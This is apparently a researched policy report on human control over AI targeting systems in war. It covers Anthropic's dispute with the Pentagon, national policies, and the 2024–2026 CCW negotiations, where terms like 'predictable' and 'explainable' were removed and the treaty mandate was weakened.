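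Anthropic did less well in a parallel case over its designation under a separate federal law on supply-chain security. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to lift the designation while the case continued, reasoning that lifting it would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. The order was not final, but the designation still kept Anthropic out of the systems it covered. In September, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven.

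Both cases concerned how the government treated a supplier, so the courts did not have to decide how much human judgment a weapon requires. Anthropic's limits also did not restrict most decision-support software. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Bloomberg in a June interview that Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, but that if it had, the use would not have crossed its red lines. A contract with those limits would still have let an officer approve targets based on an unexplained recommendation.

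### British, Israeli and Chinese policy

The British defence ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Its 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in an article on The Cove. "Control" is a stronger term than the American "judgment" because it suggests that a person directs what happens, whereas a person could exercise judgment once, before launch. But if the context determines how much involvement is enough, a British commander may have about as much freedom as an American one.

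JSP 936 helps with the problem of unexplained advice because it governs the ministry's use of AI in general, including systems that advise on targets but aren't weapons. This scope matters because in 2025 the British government announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, with delivery due in 2027. Much of the software in such a network would help people find and choose targets without firing anything itself.

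NATO's principles, which The Cove also quotes, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording has to be acceptable to many governments, but allies who use it could still expect quite different checks from an officer in a shared headquarters.

Israel's stated rules for targeting software require analysts to check each target independently, whereas the American directive requires a design that allows for judgment. The testimony about 20-second approvals, which the military disputes, suggests how far practice might depart from Israel's rule. Without published requirements for time, evidence or records, outsiders can't tell whether an analyst has complied.

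China's stated opposition to autonomous weapons depends on a narrow definition. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed the basic characteristics of such weapons, including no human control throughout the task and no way to stop them once started. A weapon with an off switch would seem to fall outside this definition, even if it chose its own targets and nobody had time to use the switch. A system that only gives yes-or-no advice would fall even further outside it, because a person still gives the order. The definition therefore gives little indication of how Chinese officers must check a machine's recommendations.

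### The case for flexible wording, and nominal approval

Armed forces have good reasons to avoid a single rule for every weapon, and flexible wording lets officials choose the form of control that suits each one. A ship's crew may have about a minute to stop a missile, while staff planning an attack on a bridge may have a week. Requiring a person to examine the evidence before every engagement would be reasonable for the attack on the bridge, but a missile could hit the ship before the crew finished. Limits on place, time and target type may also control a radar-hunting munition better than a distant operator with a poor video link.

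The other common argument is that adversaries may gain an advantage by exercising less oversight. The June memorandum asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It offers no examples, but the concern is plausible, since neither side in a war can easily verify how carefully the other reviews its targets. If one side can strike a mobile launcher in two minutes and the other needs ten, the slower side may lose aircraft or cities to missiles it could have destroyed.

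However, a fast system also has to be accurate. A force that hits 100 wrong buildings kills the people in them, uses up 100 weapons, and leaves the real targets intact. The adversary argument supports removing checks that take away more military value than they add, but a force can't identify those checks until it measures how many errors each one catches. The argument also has little bearing on a strike that could wait until morning.

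Critics mainly worry that flexible wording permits nominal approval. An hour of study or a single click could count as "appropriate" judgment, and the officials who decide which is enough usually belong to the organisation that wants more targets. The American directive gives these officials some firm duties, especially on testing, but a force can comply with its wording on judgment without showing the operator a score, a source or a reason. The directive may not apply at all to a system that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon.

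A rule could keep its flexible wording and still set a minimum standard for human judgment. For example, whenever a strike can safely wait an hour, the officer would have to open the source evidence and record a reason for approving. Air-defence crews would be unaffected, but an officer approving a strike on a man asleep in his apartment would have to look at more than his name. Commanders could avoid the rule by calling every strike urgent, so they would also have to record why a target couldn't wait, and someone outside the unit would have to read those records.

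## International negotiations on human control and explainable weapons

A government can't make an enemy's officers follow the strict rules it sets for its own. For more than a decade, states have therefore discussed common rules on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

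From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for a total of 30 days to draw up "elements of an instrument", meaning wording that a later treaty or non-binding document could use. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft called the rolling text and revised it as states proposed changes. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In November, a conference of all the member states agreed to continue work on an instrument but left open whether it will be legally binding.

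### Two standards for human control

Many campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control, under which people must understand and direct a use of force, not merely approve it. States have never agreed on a legal definition of the term. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, offers one way to make the idea concrete. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The paper treats these profiles as a basis for operators' understanding of a weapon and proposes rules on what the profiles may contain.

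The target profile of a munition that attacks radars might be a range of frequencies, which an operator can read. The profile of a weapon driven by an opaque yes-or-no classifier is every image that would score above the threshold. The operator's screen may show the label "missile launcher", but the profile could also include cranes, so a commander who knows only the label doesn't understand what the weapon will attack. Some supporters of meaningful human control might be satisfied with thorough tests that revealed much of the profile. Others could object that nobody would understand why the weapon attacked a particular truck. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify whether such tests are enough.

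The expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses a different standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Instead of defining the phrase, it lists measures that states should take:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
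- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human, for instance by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

An opaque classifier could meet this standard more easily. Suppose a munition searches a stretch of desert for launchers for 30 minutes, may attack at most twice, and then disables itself. None of these limits requires anyone to know why the classifier labels an object a launcher. Anticipating the weapon's effects is harder. If 40 civilian trucks use the area and the classifier mislabels 1% of such trucks as launchers, the chance that it mislabels at least one is about 33% (1 − 0.99^40), assuming independent errors. If the error rate in this terrain is 5%, the chance is about 87%. A commander who doesn't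 know which rate applies can't adequately anticipate what the weapon will do.

"Context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in the American directive, lets officials demand a great deal or very little. A side event at the September talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the programme of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

### "Predictable", "reliable" and "explainable"

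The December draft contained none of these words. It asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, through testing, realistic simulations and training. It also called for understandable interfaces and for measures against automation bias.

The chair's next drafts went further, and by July 2026 the text required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to keep these requirements because they help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

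A yes-or-no system could be reliable, predictable and traceable without being explainable. A classifier that identifies launchers, for example, is reliable if it is right in a high share of realistic tests, and predictable if its users know when it is likely to fail. It is traceable if engineers can reconstruct which data and software version produced a "yes", and explainable if someone can say why the system gave that answer.

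The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 2 September session, records states arguing over this wording. Mexico, Peru, Spain, Ukraine and Panama wanted to keep it. Mexico said the terms provided an understandable basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with many drones, called predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense" because any responsible user or commander would want them in a weapon.

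Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", which France had also proposed. Australia argued that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects lawful. Singapore said that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking how predictable and reliable a system must be. Singapore spoke of reinstating the qualifier, and the ICRC's description of the July draft includes the phrase "adequately predictable and reliable".

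The qualifier "adequately" is reasonable because no classifier is perfectly predictable, and a rule that demanded perfection would either ban every such weapon or be ignored. But like the "acceptable levels" of failure in the American directive, it lets each state judge its own weapons. Requiring states to set a maximum error rate before deployment and record the test conditions would leave them flexibility while giving investigators something to check.

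The British delegation also proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. This would be unusually demanding for a yes-or-no system because it covers outputs, whereas the American directive's explainability provision covers technology and data. But if the person who decides on a weapon's use is a commander who launches it hours before it produces any output, the explanation could only be general.

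The British delegation preferred to drop "traceable", saying that the term usually concerns reconstructing a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, and so is closely related to explainability. Dropping it could hamper investigators, who need records of these things even if nobody can explain the system's score.

A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered the objection that predictability is not a legal requirement. The law of war doesn't list it as a separate duty, but attackers can't take precautions or judge proportionality unless they can foresee an attack's effects. Because delegations disagreed about what the terms meant, the speaker suggested writing their substance into other paragraphs. One proposed addition would have states keep operational logs to review how a weapon had functioned.

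On 3 September, the chair, In den Bosch, presented a new draft that kept the disputed terms and clarified them. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms were legally agreed or had a shared meaning. Because understanding is hard to ensure, the draft also stopped requiring states to ensure that people understood a weapon's use and effects. States would only have to ensure that these could be understood. A test report could satisfy the new wording even if the commander who launched the weapon had never read it.

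### The last day of the September talks

Switzerland called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions. The next day, American and Russian diplomats had important parts of it removed, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, with the cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), another summary of the report, adds that smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

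The Post reported that the two delegations removed the requirement for weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Its sources were documents and three people familiar with the talks.

Public statements from the following week support much of this account. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Neither country named the delegations responsible. In den Bosch summarised the adopted report as requiring that a weapon's use and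 anticipated effects can be understood, and did not mention predictability, reliability or explainability.

The reported deletion of human target review is harder to match to the earlier texts. The December draft required a human to assess legal obligations regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, which a commander could do before launch. A duty to review every target before an attack would go much further and effectively rule out weapons that choose their targets after launch. If the deleted provision resembled the December wording, negotiators removed a useful legal check that did not require a human decision on each target.

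| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts from July to 3 September 2026 | Report adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable | Words absent; users should be able to anticipate effects adequately | Required | Removed, according to the Washington Post |
| Explainable | Word absent; states should provide understandable interfaces | Required | Use and effects must be capable of being understood, according to the chair |
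| Human assessment of targeting | A human assesses legal obligations | Detailed measures for human judgement and control | Human review of AI-identified targets removed, according to the Washington Post |
| Weapon changes its own mission parameters | Not without human intervention | Still under discussion on the last day | Limits missing, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Included | Missing, according to France |

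The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have been removed in the final hours. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, before the closed evening session, Türkiye was still explaining its interpretation of a paragraph on such parameters. A week later, France listed the limit among the subjects missing from the report. The December version would have prevented a weapon from lowering its own threshold or learning to attack a new type of target during a mission. The missing rule on modified weapons would have called for a new review when retraining significantly changed what a classifier labels as "yes".

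The adopted report still calls for control and human judgement. Italy noted that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", which could include choosing an area or a threshold beforehand. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these terms create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Türkiye also stated that the report doesn't oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

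### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide whether to negotiate. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a faster timetable, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

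Support for a treaty was broad, but under the consensus rule a single state could block one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 members of the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the middle of the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

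*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the final night. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but the account is specific about the wording. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those terms, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

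States are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, which could be a treaty protocol, a political declaration or a mixture. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also blames both countries, but mentions only Russia as objecting in the final hours.

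The change of verb matters because "negotiate" would have made it harder for a government to argue later that it had never agreed to work towards a treaty. It would not have guaranteed a treaty, since any state could still have blocked the final text. States that want the words "predictable" and "reliable" in the new instrument will have to persuade the same governments that reportedly deleted them in September.

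### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia saw no convincing case for more restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must control them, but wanted each state to choose how. The American delegation emphasised unresolved legal questions, such as how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed several years of expert talks and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

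Existing law restricts reliance on a system's unexplained yes but doesn't specify a tolerable error rate. Two states could both accept the duty to verify targets, yet one could field a classifier after 3,000 realistic trials and the other after 30. Russia's claim about reduced harm could be true of some weapons, but outsiders can't assess it without error rates measured in realistic conditions.

Austria fears that leaving these details to each government will produce many national interpretations and weaken the law. It also argued that another round of discussion wouldn't resolve disagreements that remained after the last one. South Africa likewise wanted a clear mandate to negotiate after more than ten years of talks. In den Bosch told Reuters that some see a gap in accountability because the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Nicole van Rooijen, director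 of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that delay puts civilians at risk because forces are already using AI in targeting.

Other governments have reservations about speed or form. India doesn't want rules to impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and says states face different security conditions. Türkiye opposes using the September report as the basis for a binding treaty.

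The ICRC wants a treaty to add two rules to existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it.

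These rules suit a yes-or-no classifier because they leave less for its answer to establish. Identifying an object as a tank nearly settles whether it is military, whereas the status of a bus depends on who is using it. The ICRC (2026) explains in a separate paper that cases like the bus depend on subtle, changing cues that a general target profile captures badly. It adds that users must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, which they can do only under strict limits. The proposed rules wouldn't stop a classifier from mistaking a crane for a tank. They would also exclude many lawful uses, such as attacking a lorry that an army is using to carry ammunition, which partly explains why some armed forces might resist them.

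### A machine's yes and a human's click

Even the strictest of these proposals might not apply to an officer who approves a machine's recommendation. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. If an officer approves a strike on a man whom software has marked as a fighter, and a pilot drops the bomb, people have intervened at two points. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people would prevent a drone from choosing the man by itself, but it would not prevent a force from working through a list of 37,000 names with an officer approving each one.

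Before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded the understanding that the final description covers weapons based on what they can do, not what they were designed to do. A drone that can attack on its own therefore seems to fall within the description even if its maker sells it for strikes that an operator approves. This understanding does not make headquarters software that can only recommend targets an autonomous weapon, because the software can't engage anything.

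The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. A weapon appears to fall outside the description if it attacks members of a particular tank formation that the attack's planners chose themselves, but it falls within the description if it looks for tanks in general and decides which ones to attack. The distinction is sensible when people have studied the formation, but less clear when software proposed it and an officer approved it after a glance. States could reasonably disagree about whether that officer had "determined" the group.

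An armed force might also avoid a future treaty by redesigning a weapon so that it can't fire without an officer's click, much as it can avoid the American directive's senior review.

Sari (2026), a legal scholar, would focus the definition on how operators and systems divide the work, rather than on the words that join "identify", "select" and "engage". Sari breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing that this particular person or object is the one in question. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a suspect is male does very little of this work. A rule built on these tasks could apply to both kinds of system, because it would require a state to show who or what performed each task and how well.

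Governments have practical reasons to keep decision-support software out of the talks on autonomous weapons. Such software includes maps, databases and translation tools, and a treaty that covered all of it would be much harder to draft and verify. The CCW is also an agreement about weapons. But the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with wider discussions of military AI. A narrower rule could cover only software that recommends people or objects for attack, which would include Lavender and Maven but not translation tools.

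### Routes outside the CCW

Several non-binding initiatives cover decision support. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It applies to software that informs decisions as well as to weapons, and calls for people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. It addresses the problem of an officer who receives a yes without an explanation more directly than the CCW texts do. But it relies on each state to police itself, and doesn't require a minimum time for review or access to the source evidence.

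The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, are also voluntary. Support for their documents has fallen. According to CIGI, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the 2024 summit in Seoul. China did not, although it had endorsed the declaration in The Hague. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the following summit endorsed its Pathways to Action, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. Governments may find it easier to sign general principles than the instructions that officers and software buyers would need to apply them.

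The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI as a whole. In June 2026, governments and non-governmental groups met in Geneva for three days to discuss its opportunities and risks, including those of targeting and decision-making tools, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The informal meeting could suggest next steps to the Assembly but could not adopt rules. The United States, one of the main users of such tools, did not attend and so could not explain there how its officers check them.

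The Assembly votes by majority, so it avoids the veto that has shaped the CCW talks. In late October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold. Such resolutions don't bind states as a treaty does, but the Assembly can start treaty negotiations. A group of willing states could also negotiate on their own, as governments did in the 1990s when the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines.

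Either route could produce a treaty that required predictable weapons and covered recommendation software. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine ban and would probably also stay out of this treaty. South Africa and South Korea warn that moving the talks would fragment the rules, and want to keep the major military powers involved. A treaty without those powers could still bind its members' armies and affect what they buy. Companies selling them targeting software might have to build in the logs, test records and evidence screens that the treaty required, and other customers could then ask for the same features.
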